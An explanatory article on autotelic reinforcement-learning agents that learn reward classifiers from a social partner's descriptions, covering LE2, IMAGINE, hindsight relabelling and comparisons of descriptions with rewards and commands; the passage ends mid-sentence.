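# Rewards learned from a social partner's descriptions in agents that set their own goals

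## What is an autotelic agent, and where do its rewards come from?

An autotelic agent is a learning program, often one that controls a robot or a simulated body, that represents, chooses and pursues its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The word combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a name for such agents in their survey of the field, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The idea grew out of developmental robotics, which models learning machines on children. A child stacking cups, for example, learns skills without being told to do it or rewarded by anyone else.

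In one line of this research, a social partner (a person, program or model) watches the agent and describes in words what it did. Without being given a score, the agent learns a reward function from these descriptions. The reward function here is a classifier that takes a state of the world and a goal written in language, and outputs whether the state fulfils the goal.

### Reinforcement learning, with one goal and with many

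In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action given the state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole attempt, called an episode. Later rewards usually count a little less, so the quantity to maximize is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

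Suppose a robot in a kitchen is trained to put a knife in the cutlery drawer. The state consists of the positions of the arm, the knife and the drawer. The actions are small movements of the arm and gripper. The reward is 1 when the knife is in the drawer and 0 otherwise. At first the robot moves at random. Occasionally the knife lands in the drawer by luck, and training makes the movements that led there more likely. After many attempts the robot has a policy that puts the knife in the drawer, but it can't do any other task.

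Goal-conditioned learning removes that restriction. The policy takes both the state and the goal as input, so a single neural network can handle "put the knife in the drawer", "open the fridge" and "put the apple on the counter", and what the robot learns about gripping for one goal helps with the others. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Kaelbling's 1993 work. Early systems kept a separate policy for each goal. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced these with one goal-conditioned network and found that it generalized well to new goals.

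An agent with many goals needs more than one reward, because each goal needs its own test of success. The survey therefore defines a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact code that the policy takes as input, such as target coordinates or a list of numbers that encodes a sentence, and R_g is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. Without R_g, "open the fridge" would be only an extra input to the network, and training could not connect it with fridges.

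### Who checks that the agent has reached its goal?

In the usual set-up, engineers fix the list of goals and write a check for each one. Sometimes the check is easy to write. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target points, and the check was whether the object lay within a fixed distance of the target. Rewards that also guide the robot along the way take more work. The same paper cites an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to stack one brick on another. Many ordinary goals have no coordinates. To reward "hide the knife", a designer would have to write down everything that counts as hidden.

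Needing a designer to write a check for whether each goal has been achieved is a nuisance for a robot with one fixed job, but it limits what an autotelic agent can learn. The agent can choose among goals, but it can only practise those that come with a check, because without one it gets no reward and its policy does not improve. If the designer wrote checks only for drawers, fridges and counters, the agent can only practise goals involving those objects. Most approaches nonetheless work this way, according to Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*.

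Researchers have tried to get around this limit without using language. One option is to reward the agent for novelty or for events it failed to predict. This needs no checks, but the reward isn't tied to any particular goal, so the agent doesn't learn a set of skills that someone could request by name. Another option is to let the agent learn a compressed code for the images it sees, pick a point in that code as its goal, and compute the reward from how close it gets. But Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* that such an agent can only pick goals that resemble effects it has already produced. Images are also very restrictive as goals, because a picture of a red cup in the gripper fixes the whole scene, whereas "grasp any red thing" leaves nearly all of it open.

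Not every agent described as autotelic learns to tell whether it has reached its goals. The survey applies the word to any agent that selects its own goals, including simple versions that take the goal representations and reward functions as given. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), for example, the agent uses a large language model as its policy in a text-only world. It learns to estimate its own chance of success at each goal and favours goals for which that estimate has recently changed the most. It mastered the full set of goals, which earlier methods did only when an expert had sorted the goals into groups for them. But the problem statement supplies the binary function that defines success, so the agent learns to choose goals well without learning what counts as reaching them.

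The second one has not gone away with better models. *Is this machine playing?* *Is this machine playing?* (2026)

 puts that question to language-model agents in a simulated world, and its review of related systems is telling: where language models now write training problems, researchers still filter or tune the problems with explicit measures of interest, with rewards, or with programs that verify the answer. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls the construction of agents that represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals a major open challenge.

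### Hindsight relabelling

Even with a perfect check of whether a goal has been reached, a new agent almost never succeeds, and it learns nothing from a long run of zero rewards. Hindsight relabelling makes use of these failures by replaying past experience as if the agent had been pursuing a goal that it happened to achieve.

Suppose the kitchen robot's goal is "put the knife in the drawer", but it drops the knife on the counter. The episode gets a reward of 0 for that goal. The training software copies the episode, changes the goal to "put the knife on the counter" and recomputes the reward, which is now 1. The copy is sound evidence because the goal affects what the robot does but not how knives fall. The only technical condition is that the learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from behaviour produced by a different policy or by the same policy with a different goal.

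Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how much relabelling helps. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target pattern. The agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent will in practice never hit the target. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but the same algorithm with relabelling solved it up to 50 bits.

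The method needs a check for every goal, and a way to go from a state to a goal which that state fulfils, so that the software knows what to swap in. Both are trivial when goals are positions, because the place where the object ended up is the goal it achieved. Both are harder when goals are sentences, because something has to establish that the scene in front of the robot counts as "the knife is on the counter".

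### The social partner and the basic loop

*Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent built around a social partner's descriptions. Its algorithm, LE2, starts with no list of goals and no reward. The agent controls a simulated robot arm with two sticks, each of which can pick up a matching object, and the partner responds to each episode with sentences such as "Grasp the magnetic stick". A year later, *Language as a Cognitive Tool* introduced IMAGINE, whose agent is a hand in a flat simulated world called Playground. The hand can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water.

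Before this, most agents that worked with language followed instructions. They received a command and then a reward from outside. When researchers did learn the reward function, they relied on expert knowledge, either a dataset of expert examples (Bahdanau and colleagues) or a known model of how the environment behaves (Fu and colleagues).

LE2 and IMAGINE share a loop:

1. The agent picks a goal from its list and acts for one episode. At the very beginning the list is empty, so it feeds its policy random numbers in place of a goal.
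2. The partner examines the final state and describes what the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was aiming for it.
3. The agent adds every sentence that is new to its list of known goals.
4. The agent trains its reward function on pairs of final states and sentences, so that it learns to recognize when each sentence holds.
5. The agent practises. It replays stored episodes, uses the reward function to find goals that those episodes fulfilled, relabels them accordingly and updates its policy. Then it starts again.

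To some degree, the agent discovers easier goals before harder ones without anyone setting the order. LE2's partner has 51 sentences for describing what the agent does. Random arm movements are enough to prompt "Shift the hand to the left." The partner tends to say "Move the magnet to the center" only after the agent has practiced a good deal with sticks, because the arm must first grasp the right stick and use it to pick up the magnet.

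IMAGINE also lets the agent set imagined goals, which its partner has never described, by recombining words from known goals. For example, the agent infers from "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, then composes "grow green tree" from "grasp green tree". No designer has given the agent a check for these goals either, so it can judge whether it has achieved them only with its learned reward function.

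In the experiments, however, the partner in both systems was itself a hand-written function with a fixed repertoire. The designers had moved their checks from the agent into the partner, and the agent saw only the partner's sentences. With this arrangement, a person could in principle take over the partner's role by watching and talking, without programming. Lair and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. In the 2023 work, Colas and colleagues used a language model as the partner instead.

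### How a yes-or-no judge goes wrong

A learned reward function is a binary classifier that labels a goal as "achieved" or "not achieved" in a given state. A false negative withholds the reward when the agent has achieved its goal. A false positive rewards the agent when it has not achieved its goal, and training then pushes the policy towards the behaviour that was wrongly rewarded.

Imagine 100 final states from the kitchen, with the goal "put the knife in the drawer". The counts are invented:

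| | Knife in the drawer | Knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "achieved" | 6 | 2 |
| Verdict "not achieved" | 4 | 88 |

The classifier is right in 94 cases out of 100, but one that always answered "not achieved" would be right in 90, so precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of "achieved" verdicts that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real successes that the classifier identifies, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of the two values.

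F1 does not show which kind of error is more common. If the 2 and the 4 in the table were swapped, the classifier would make four false positives and two false negatives. Precision would be 0.60 and recall 0.75, but F1 would still be 0.67. The two classifiers are not equivalent for an agent that trains on their verdicts.

Lopsided counts like these are normal in practice. For some of LE2's goals, up to 95% of the examples that the agent collected were negative, because most of the time an agent has not achieved any given goal. Lair and colleagues also found that a single overall score can mislead. Precision and recall looked almost perfect from the start of training when computed for the whole model, but took around 80,000 episodes to reach that level when computed for each goal and then averaged. Errors on individual goals matter most when the agent has only just discovered the goal, because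 it can get stuck if its reward function cannot yet detect success.

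## How is a partner's description turned into a reward?

A description is a sentence about how one episode ended, but the agent must be able to judge whether any state it reaches meets any goal on its list. The software therefore turns the sentence into numbers, collects examples of both success and failure, and trains a classifier on them. LE2 did this with off-the-shelf parts. IMAGINE replaced most of them with a neural network that learns what the words mean from the same data.

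### LE2: averaged word vectors and a random forest

The arm in LE2 moves in a flat simulated world. It has three joints and a gripper, so each action is four numbers. It grasps a stick by closing the gripper near the handle. The two sticks can pick up two objects, a magnet and an item that the partner calls "the scratch". At every step the agent receives 17 numbers for the joint angles and the positions of the gripper, handles, stick ends and objects. It also receives the change in each number since the start of the episode.

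Of the partner's 51 sentences, 45 describe the five things that can move: the hand, the two sticks and the two objects. For each, the partner can report four shifts (right, left, higher, lower) and five places (the centre and four corner areas). The other six sentences report that the arm has grasped a stick, brought a stick closer to its object, or grasped an object. To judge the shifts, the agent needs the changes as well as the positions, since a snapshot of the magnet doesn't show whether it has moved left.

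Lair and colleagues turned each sentence into numbers with GloVe, a published table that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. LE2 averages the lists for the words in a sentence. Averaging ignores word order, so "bring the stick to the magnet" and "bring the magnet to the stick" would have the same average. This does no harm with this partner, because none of the 51 sentences is a rearrangement of another.

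LE2 then turns the partner's descriptions into training examples. Suppose the agent has 20 known goals, and after an episode the partner mentions three of them. LE2 stores three examples of success, each pairing the final state with one of the mentioned goals, and 17 examples of failure, one for each known goal the partner did not mention. The partner never says which goals the agent failed to reach. LE2 can treat unmentioned goals as not achieved only because the partner reports every goal on its list that the agent reached.

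This produces plenty of data, but failures far outnumber successes, and recently discovered goals have few examples of either kind. LE2 therefore resamples the data before training, drawing a similar share of examples for each goal where it can and making sure that at least 20% of them are successes.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of decision trees that are each trained on a different random sample of the data. Lair and colleagues chose it because it did well with little data in preliminary tests and trains quickly, which matters when the program has to refit it repeatedly as the agent discovers goals.

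LE2 also steers the agent towards episodes that will give the classifier useful examples. Each known goal has a rarity score, equal to 1 divided by the number of descriptions of it that the agent has collected. The value of targeting a goal g is then

value(g) = Σᵢ p(dᵢ | g) × rarity(gᵢ),

where p(dᵢ | g) is how often the partner has recently described goal i when the agent was aiming for g. If the partner has described one outcome 1,000 times and another 10 times, a further description of the less common one counts 100 times as much. Aiming to grasp the magnetic stick therefore tends to be worth more than aiming to move the hand, because an arm that holds the stick sometimes moves the magnet, and the partner has seldom had occasion to mention the magnet.

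Lair and colleagues compared the agent that learned its reward from descriptions with the same agent given the true reward function, meaning the designers' own checks. They tested both every 600 training episodes on all 51 goals. The agent with the true reward did best, with a success rate of at most 98%. The agent that learned from descriptions did about as well on roughly the first half of the goals, which were simpler, but fell behind on the harder half, although it went on to master almost all of them.

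Lair and colleagues attributed the lag to the classifier, whose early judgments on a new goal were not accurate enough. In the run they show in detail, the policy's success rate on "move the magnet to the bottom right area" rose right after the classifier learned to recognize that goal. So the main drawback of learning the reward was the delay. But the comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the partner's sentences came from the same hard-coded checks as the true reward. The agent was therefore learning from perfectly accurate reports in fixed wording. The experiment measures how hard it is to reconstruct a set of checks from labelled final states, but it doesn't test how hard it is to understand a person.

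### Playground and its partner

In IMAGINE, the agent is a small disc that starts each episode in the middle of a square world called Playground. Each action combines a horizontal move, a vertical move and a gripper command. Each episode has three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Every object is a shade of red, blue or green, and its size, shade and starting position vary between episodes. The agent grasps an object by touching it and closing the gripper, if it isn't already holding something. Animals grow when given water or food, plants grow only when given water, and furniture doesn't grow.

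The language and the world are both small. Goals begin with "go", "grasp" or "grow". "Go" takes one of nine zones, such as "center" or "top left". "Grasp" and "grow" take either a colour, or "any", followed by an object type or a category such as "animal" or "furniture", or a phrase of the form "any red thing". Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals, although the word lists they print yield 255. They held back 64 of these as a test set, which leaves about 190 that the partner can mention.

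The state includes a marker for "cat" or "cactus", but only the partner's language groups objects into categories, so the agent has to work out from the partner's descriptions which objects count as animals.

At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal. Before describing anything, the partner arranges the scene to make that goal possible. If the goal is "grasp red cat", the partner adds a red cat. If the goal begins with "grow", it also adds a suitable supply. Random objects fill the remaining places so that the agent can stumble on something new. There is one random object when the agent wants to grow something and three when it only wants to go somewhere. Colas and colleagues modelled the partner's role in arranging the scene on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children learn best when an adult helps them with tasks slightly beyond what they can already do.

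This help matters a great deal for the reward function, because with 32 types and three colours, a random scene of three objects would contain a red cat only about 3% of the time, and the agent would have few chances to produce an example of grasping one. A person in the partner's role in the real world would have to set out the objects as well as describe what the agent does.

When it describes the final state, the partner has three properties by default:

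- It is precise: everything it says is true.
- It is exhaustive: it mentions every outcome in its repertoire that the agent achieved.
- It is always present: it comments on every episode.

If the partner were imprecise, the agent would store failures as successes in its training data. If the partner omitted things, the agent would store successes as failures. If the partner were sometimes absent, the agent could no longer infer anything from its silence. Colas and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS, where reviewers found the experiments careful but objected that the assumptions about the partner were strong and that 256 goals in a very constrained language were few. Colas and colleagues tested partners that were less thorough or less often present, but always kept them truthful.

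### From a sentence to a labelled example

In IMAGINE, the partner's sentences begin with "you", as in "you grasp red cat". IMAGINE deletes "you" and leaves "grasp red cat", a goal the agent can aim for. This works because, in this language, a description of an outcome and the goal of producing it differ only by the pronoun. LE2 does not need this step because its partner already uses phrases like "Grasp the magnetic stick".

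The agent then labels the final state s_T by storing a triple (s_T, g, r) for every known goal g, where r is 1 if the partner mentioned g and 0 otherwise. As in LE2, the agent assumes that a goal the partner did not mention was not achieved.

The agent infers failure from a partner's silence only for known goals, which are goals the partner has described before. An exhaustive partner would describe a known goal again if the agent achieved it again, so silence about it is good evidence of failure. Silence about any other sentence is not evidence, because the partner may never use that sentence. This includes sentences for imagined goals, so IMAGINE stores no labels for those goals and relies on what the reward function has learned from related ones.

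### How the network reaches a verdict

The reward function takes the state s and a list of 100 numbers, g, that encodes the goal. Its formula is

R(s, g) = OR( f(s₁ ⊙ α), f(s₂ ⊙ α), f(s₃ ⊙ α) ).

Reading it from the inside out:

1. The program splits the state into three parts, one for each object. Each part s₁, s₂ or s₃ holds the data on that object together with the data on the agent's own body. The object has 39 numbers: 32 for its type (a 1 in the place for "cat", say, and 0 everywhere else), two for position, three for colour, one for size and one for whether the agent is holding it. The body has three: two for position and one for the gripper. Each part also includes the change in all of these since the episode began, which makes 84 numbers.
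2. A one-layer network turns the goal's code g into α, a list of 84 weights between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the weights fade out some features of the object and keep others.
3. A small neural network f turns the weighted features into one score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether this object fulfils the goal. The same f scores all three objects.
4. OR returns 1, "achieved", if at least one score is above 0.5. Otherwise it returns 0.

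If the goal is "grasp red cat" and the scene contains a red cat in the agent's grip, a blue sofa and a green cactus, the scores might be 0.96, 0.03 and 0.02 (invented numbers). The goal counts as achieved because one score exceeds 0.5. For a goal that involves no object, such as "go top left", all three scores should be high, because each part of the state includes the position of the agent's body.

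Colas and colleagues plotted the weights from one training run. For "go top", the weights pick out the agent's vertical position. For "grow" goals, they pick out the change in the object's size, which is why the state has to include changes. Less intuitively, the network learned to detect the wrong object type rather than the right one. If the goal mentions a dog, the weight on the "dog" entry is close to 0 and the weights on the other 31 types are high. Multiplying by these weights removes the object's type marker if it is a dog, so a marker that remains means the object is wrong. Category words work the same way, so "living thing" suppresses the entries for all the animals and plants.

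Training through the OR also teaches the reward function which object a description refers to, even though the partner describes the whole scene and never points at the object. When the label is "achieved", at least one object must score above 0.5, and when it is "not achieved", all three must score below. Over many scenes with different other objects present, the only way to meet both conditions is to give high scores to the right object. The error signal has to pass back through the OR during training, and a hard yes-or-no rule would block it, so Colas and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate an OR and used that instead.

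Because the same f scores every object, what the agent learns about cats also does not depend on the cat's position in the list. Colas and colleagues compared this design with a "flat" network that takes in the whole scene at once, training both on 50,000 stored trajectories. On goals that the partner describes, the object-by-object version had an F1 score of 0.98. The flat version had a score of 0.60, which was too low for a policy to learn from.

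However, f receives only one object at a time, so it cannot detect a relation between two objects. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, extended the formula to goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", which means grasping something that began the episode to the right of a dog. Their version of f scores pairs of objects, and the OR runs over all the pairs. On training goals, F1 was 0.92 for goals involving two objects and 0.98 for goals involving one. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of objects, from six pairs for four objects to 190 for 20.

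### Learning what the words mean

LE2's word vectors were fixed in advance, so the robot arm's experience could not change the vector for "magnet". A random forest also cannot pass its errors back to the word vectors. Lair and colleagues suggested training the language component on the task itself, and IMAGINE does this.

Its language encoder is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The encoder outputs g, the list of 100 numbers in the formula. Colas and colleagues used no pre-trained language model because they wanted the agent to start out knowing no language, like an infant. So at first "red" is an arbitrary symbol to the agent, no closer to "blue" than to "cat".

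The encoder and the reward function then learn together from the partner's labels. When the agent ends up holding a red cat, the label for "grasp red cat" is 1 and the label for "grasp blue cat", if the agent knows that goal, is 0. The state is the same and only the colour word differs, so the network can get both labels right only if that word changes how it treats colour. Similarly, if the label for "grow red cat" is 0, the network has to use the verb to distinguish that goal from "grasp red cat". The inferred failures are essential because a network trained only on successes could fit the data perfectly by always predicting "achieved".

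Colas and colleagues projected the encoder's sentence codes from one run onto a flat map to see what it had learned. Sentences clustered mainly by verb and then by colour, while object types showed no clear pattern. The policy takes the same codes as input, but the encoder learns only from the reward function's data.

IMAGINE updates the encoder and the reward function every 1,200 episodes and keeps the reward function frozen between updates. Each training batch has 512 examples and includes every known goal at least once, with successes making up 20% of the examples for each goal. An update stops early if F1 on held-out recent examples stops improving. If the partner first mentions a goal just after an update, the agent can pursue it at once, but it may practise for more than a thousand episodes with a reward function that has never trained on that goal.

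### How verdicts become practice

The policy does not receive the partner's labels directly. The agent practises using hindsight relabelling, which IMAGINE applies to single transitions (a state, an action and the next state).

To relabel a transition, the program needs a goal that the transition fulfilled. The reward function can't supply one directly, because it only outputs whether a given state fulfills a given sentence. Some earlier systems used a hand-written function that describes states, or a second network trained to generate descriptions. IMAGINE instead takes 40 candidate goals for each transition, which can be known or imagined, and runs the reward function on all of them. Half of the time, it replaces the original goal with one of the candidates judged achieved, if there are any. The aim is for about half the transitions in each batch to carry a reward. Karch and colleagues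 describe the same search with 50 candidates.

Forty candidates are enough to find a fulfilled goal for most states in which the agent has done anything, but not for all. If a state fulfils six of 190 known goals and the program draws its 40 candidates at random from those 190, it will find at least one match about three times in four. If the state fulfils only one, the program will find it about one time in five.

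### One episode, step by step

Suppose the agent knows seven goals early in training: "go top left", "go center", "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp green cactus", "grasp blue sofa" and "grow red cat". It picks "grasp red cat" and announces it. The partner puts a red cat in the scene, and the random draw adds a blue sofa and a green cactus. The agent moves right, closes its gripper on the cat, and carries it back through the middle and up to the top left, where the episode ends.

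The partner now describes the final state. Here is what the agent stores:

| Sentence | True of the final state? | Does the partner mention it? | Label stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| go top left | yes | yes | 1 |
| grasp red cat | yes | yes | 1 |
| grasp any cat | yes | yes | 1 |
| grasp any red thing | yes | yes (new to the agent) | 1 |
| grasp red living_thing | yes | yes (new to the agent) | 1 |
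| grasp any living_thing | yes | yes (new to the agent) | 1 |
| go center | no | no | 0 |
| grasp green cactus | no | no | 0 |
| grasp blue sofa | no | no | 0 |
| grow red cat | no | no | 0 |
| grasp red animal | yes | no (test set) | none |
| grasp any animal | yes | no (test set) | none |

The agent aimed for one goal and got six successes, three of them for goals it had never come across. It now has ten known goals. The table leaves out "go top" and "go left" because Colas and colleagues do not say whether those zones include the corners.

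The last two rows are exceptions. The agent is holding a red animal, but the partner doesn't say so, because Colas and colleagues put every goal that combines "grasp" with "animal" in the test set to check later whether the agent understands a combination it has never heard described. The partner therefore gives all the true descriptions in the training set, but no others. Because the agent has never heard "grasp red animal", it stores no label for that sentence, and its data contain no error. If the program instead treated every unmentioned sentence as a failure, it would label this one 0 and teach the reward function that holding a red cat doesn't count as grasping a red animal.

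The same protection holds if the agent comes up with "grasp red animal" by itself. It could do so once the partner has said "grow red animal", since "grasp red cat" and "grow red cat" already suggest that the two verbs are interchangeable. The agent would then add the sentence to its imagined goals and could pursue it and collect rewards for it, but the sentence would still have no labels.

Later, the program draws a transition from the middle of the episode, when the agent was passing through the centre holding the cat. The partner never commented on that moment. The program checks its 40 candidate goals. Suppose they include "go center" and "grasp any cat", and the reward function accepts both. If the program swaps in "go center", the transition counts as a success for that goal, even though the episode's final state did not satisfy it.

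### Trained on last moments, applied to every moment

The reward function trains only on labeled final states, but it has to evaluate states in the replay memory, most of which come from earlier in an episode.

This is convenient because the partner needs to speak only once per episode. It also recovers outcomes that the partner never had a chance to report. If the agent picks up the cat and drops it before the end, the partner doesn't mention a grasp because the final state doesn't show one. But the steps during which the agent held the cat are still in memory, and the reward function can recognize them, so the agent can use them to practice "grasp red cat".

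Training the reward function on final states could also go wrong if they differ systematically from other states. Colas and colleagues checked for this by training it on final states and testing it on stored states from any point in other episodes. It still reached an F1 score of 0.98 on described goals, so in this world, at least, the difference between final and earlier states did little harm.

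The source of the episodes mattered more. Karch and colleagues first trained a reward function on 50,000 episodes from an agent that moved at random, and it did poorly because some goals had hardly any successes. They got good results only with episodes from an agent that had already been learning alongside its reward function. The policy needs a decent reward function to improve, but the reward function improves only if the policy produces successes to label. Learning can still start because some goals, like moving to a zone, are easy enough to reach by accident, and the partner helps with the others by placing the right objects in the scene. When both learned together in the full system, the final policy reached an average of 95% of the described goals in new scenes.

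Judging one state at a time also limits goals to those that can be recognized from the current state or its difference from the start of the episode. That is enough for "grow", since the cat is larger than it was, but not for "shake the bush" or "grasp the cat and let go of it again". Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, therefore trained a classifier that takes in the whole 30-step episode and estimates the probability that a sentence is true of it. Their partner's language had a past tense, so "was grasp red chameleon" meant the agent had held a red chameleon and then released it. The language could also refer to objects by where they used to be, as in "grasp thing was bottom of table".

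R(S, W) is the predicted probability that sentence W is true of episode S, and r(S, W) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Training minimizes the average of the loss L(R(S, W), r(S, W)), which grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. Examples of success came from sentences the partner uttered, and examples of failure came from false sentences that the program generated from the grammar.

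Karch and colleagues tried several versions of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The versions that tracked each object through time did best. The ones that first merged all the objects at each moment into a single summary scored 0.75 on the hardest sentences, below the 0.80 of a simpler recurrent network. These results support IMAGINE's design, which keeps objects separate, but the experiment tested only the classifier. A scripted bot generated all 56,837 episodes, and no agent learned to act from the classifier's outputs.

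## Why have the partner describe instead of instruct or score?

A partner can give an agent a command before the episode ("grasp red cat"), answer yes or no afterwards about whether the agent reached its goal, or describe whatever the agent brought about. Most research on agents that take in language uses commands. The partners in LE2 and IMAGINE only describe. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), two of whom had also worked on IMAGINE, call this a deliberate choice in IMAGINE's case.

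### How many labels does each remark yield?

A command gives the agent a goal but no way to tell whether it has achieved it. It therefore provides no labels for the reward function, and systems that use commands need a reward from somewhere else. A yes-or-no score provides one label, for the goal the agent was pursuing. An exhaustive description provides a label for every goal the agent knows, because any goal the partner doesn't mention counts as not achieved. Playground's partner can mention 192 goals (256 minus the 64 test goals), so once the agent knows them all, each episode provides 192 labels.

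| | Command beforehand | Yes or no about the pursued goal | Exhaustive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per episode, with 192 known goals | 0 | 1 | 192 |
| Can it give the agent a new goal? | yes | no | yes, if the agent has just achieved it |
| Must the partner know the agent's goal? | the partner sets it | yes | no |
| Must someone think of the outcome beforehand? | yes | yes | no |

If the partner only answered yes or no and the agent spread its attempts evenly, the agent would get about six answers per goal in the 1,200 episodes between updates of the reward function, compared with 1,200 labels per goal from descriptions. Most of the early answers would be "no". If the agent succeeded 5% of the time, it would hear "yes" 60 times, so at least 132 of the 192 goals would have no example of success.

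However, the reward function doesn't learn 192 times as much from 192 labels as from one. It learns little from a failure on "grasp blue sofa" if there is no sofa in the scene. It learns much more from near misses, such as "grasp blue cat" when the agent is holding a red cat. The number of labels also depends on the partner mentioning everything. Colas and colleagues tried a partner that gives one positive and one negative description per episode, which yields two labels.

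### Couldn't the partner just say yes or no?

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues asked for real-world examples in which a person is available to label the goals an agent has reached, but not to say whether it reached the goal it had set. The reviewer thought the paper, as it stood, seemed to offer insights comparable to those of research on agents that follow instructions.

It's hard to find a partner who can describe what an agent did but can't score it. Anyone who can say "you grasped the red cat" can also answer the question "did I grasp the red cat?" In IMAGINE the partner even knows which goal to score, because the agent announces it at the start of the episode. There are a few exceptions, such as a person who walks in halfway through a robot's attempt, or who narrates a recording without knowing what the robot was trying to do.

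But the case for descriptions doesn't depend on such situations. An agent can already tell from an exhaustive description whether it reached its goal. If it was pursuing "grasp red cat", it only has to check whether the partner mentioned it. The question is whether the other labels are worth the partner's extra effort.

In the published paper, Colas and colleagues argue that feedback after the fact is easier to give, especially when nobody knows in advance what effects are possible and so can't list the possible instructions. This is a good argument against instructions. Someone with a new robot arm might never think of asking it to spin a cup on its rim, but could easily describe the spin after seeing it.

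This argument is weaker against yes-or-no answers, because the agent could propose the goal and the person would only have to watch. But if the partner only ever said "yes" or "no", the agent would have no sentences to start from, and a designer would have to write the list of goals. So I'd revise the argument slightly to say that descriptions supply the goals as well as the labels.

Playground can't test whether people find descriptions easier to give, because its partner is a script and the designers knew in advance what the script could describe. The main experiments also don't include an agent whose partner only answers yes or no, so they don't measure how much the extra labels help.

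### Descriptions compared with rewards

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring this. Its agents don't choose their own goals but try to carry out requests given in English. The study compared three kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher: a description of what the agent did, a reward at the end of the attempt, and a demonstration of the correct actions.

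Suppose the request is "turn right, walk to the kitchen", and the agent turns right but ends up in the bedroom. The teacher replies "turn right, walk to the bedroom". The agent treats this description as a request it has fulfilled, and trains its policy to take the same path whenever it receives that request. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but there is no reward function. With only a reward of 0, the agent would not have known that the right turn was correct.

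Nguyen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the agent moved through photorealistic homes and succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the right place. In the other, it edited words by writing regular expressions, which are short formulas for finding and replacing text. For example, when told to "replace all n with c", it had to turn "embolden" into "emboldec".

| Feedback | Success in navigation | Success in word editing | Responses needed (navigation / editing) |
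|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 / 118,000 |
| Description | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 / 573,000 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 20.5% | 0.0% | not reached |
| Graded reward | 11.3% | 0.0% | not reached |

The last column gives how many teacher responses the agent needed to reach a success rate of 30% in navigation or 85% in editing on validation examples. Agents trained on rewards still had not reached these rates after more than a million responses. Agents trained on descriptions needed five to nine times as many responses as those trained on demonstrations, but the teacher didn't need to know how to operate the agent or write a regular expression.

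Besides getting different feedback, the agent that learned from descriptions had a separate exploration policy, which it used for some of its attempts, especially early in training. This policy produced plausible behaviour, such as paths that avoid walls and don't loop. Without it, the agent's success rate on validation examples was 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in editing. The agents trained on rewards had to learn from their own attempts. So descriptions worked much better than rewards in this experiment, but only when the agent had help doing things worth describing. IMAGINE's partner gives a different kind of help by putting suitable objects in the scene.

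The teacher's descriptions also gave the agent something close to a yes or no on its attempt. When the attempt was near enough to the correct one, the teacher replied with one of the requests that people had written for that task.

A true description can also fail to identify what the agent did. If the teacher sees only "embolden" become "emboldec", both "replace all n with c" and "replace the last letter with c" fit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had the teacher look at several word pairs before describing the change. If the teacher also sees "now" become "cow", only the first description fits.

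Their theoretical analysis shows why this matters. It covers tasks with a single action and a teacher whose descriptions are perfectly consistent with the requests. After t rounds of training, the distance between the average distribution of the agent's behaviour and the correct one is at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln|A| / t),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well descriptions distinguish between them. The number of actions matters surprisingly little: going from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only about 41%. But if two actions always lead to the same descriptions, σ is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

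### Descriptions compared with commands

That experiment doesn't show whether descriptions work better than commands, because every agent in it received a request. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) does compare the two, but there a description states how much some feature of the world is worth. In LE2, IMAGINE and the work of Nguyen and colleagues, a description reports what the agent did.

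Their example is a guide who advises someone picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3. The learner doesn't know these values. It visits H patches of three mushrooms each and picks one mushroom from each patch, but the guide can see only the first patch and can make only one remark. The remark is either an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") or a description ("green is worth +2"). Its value is

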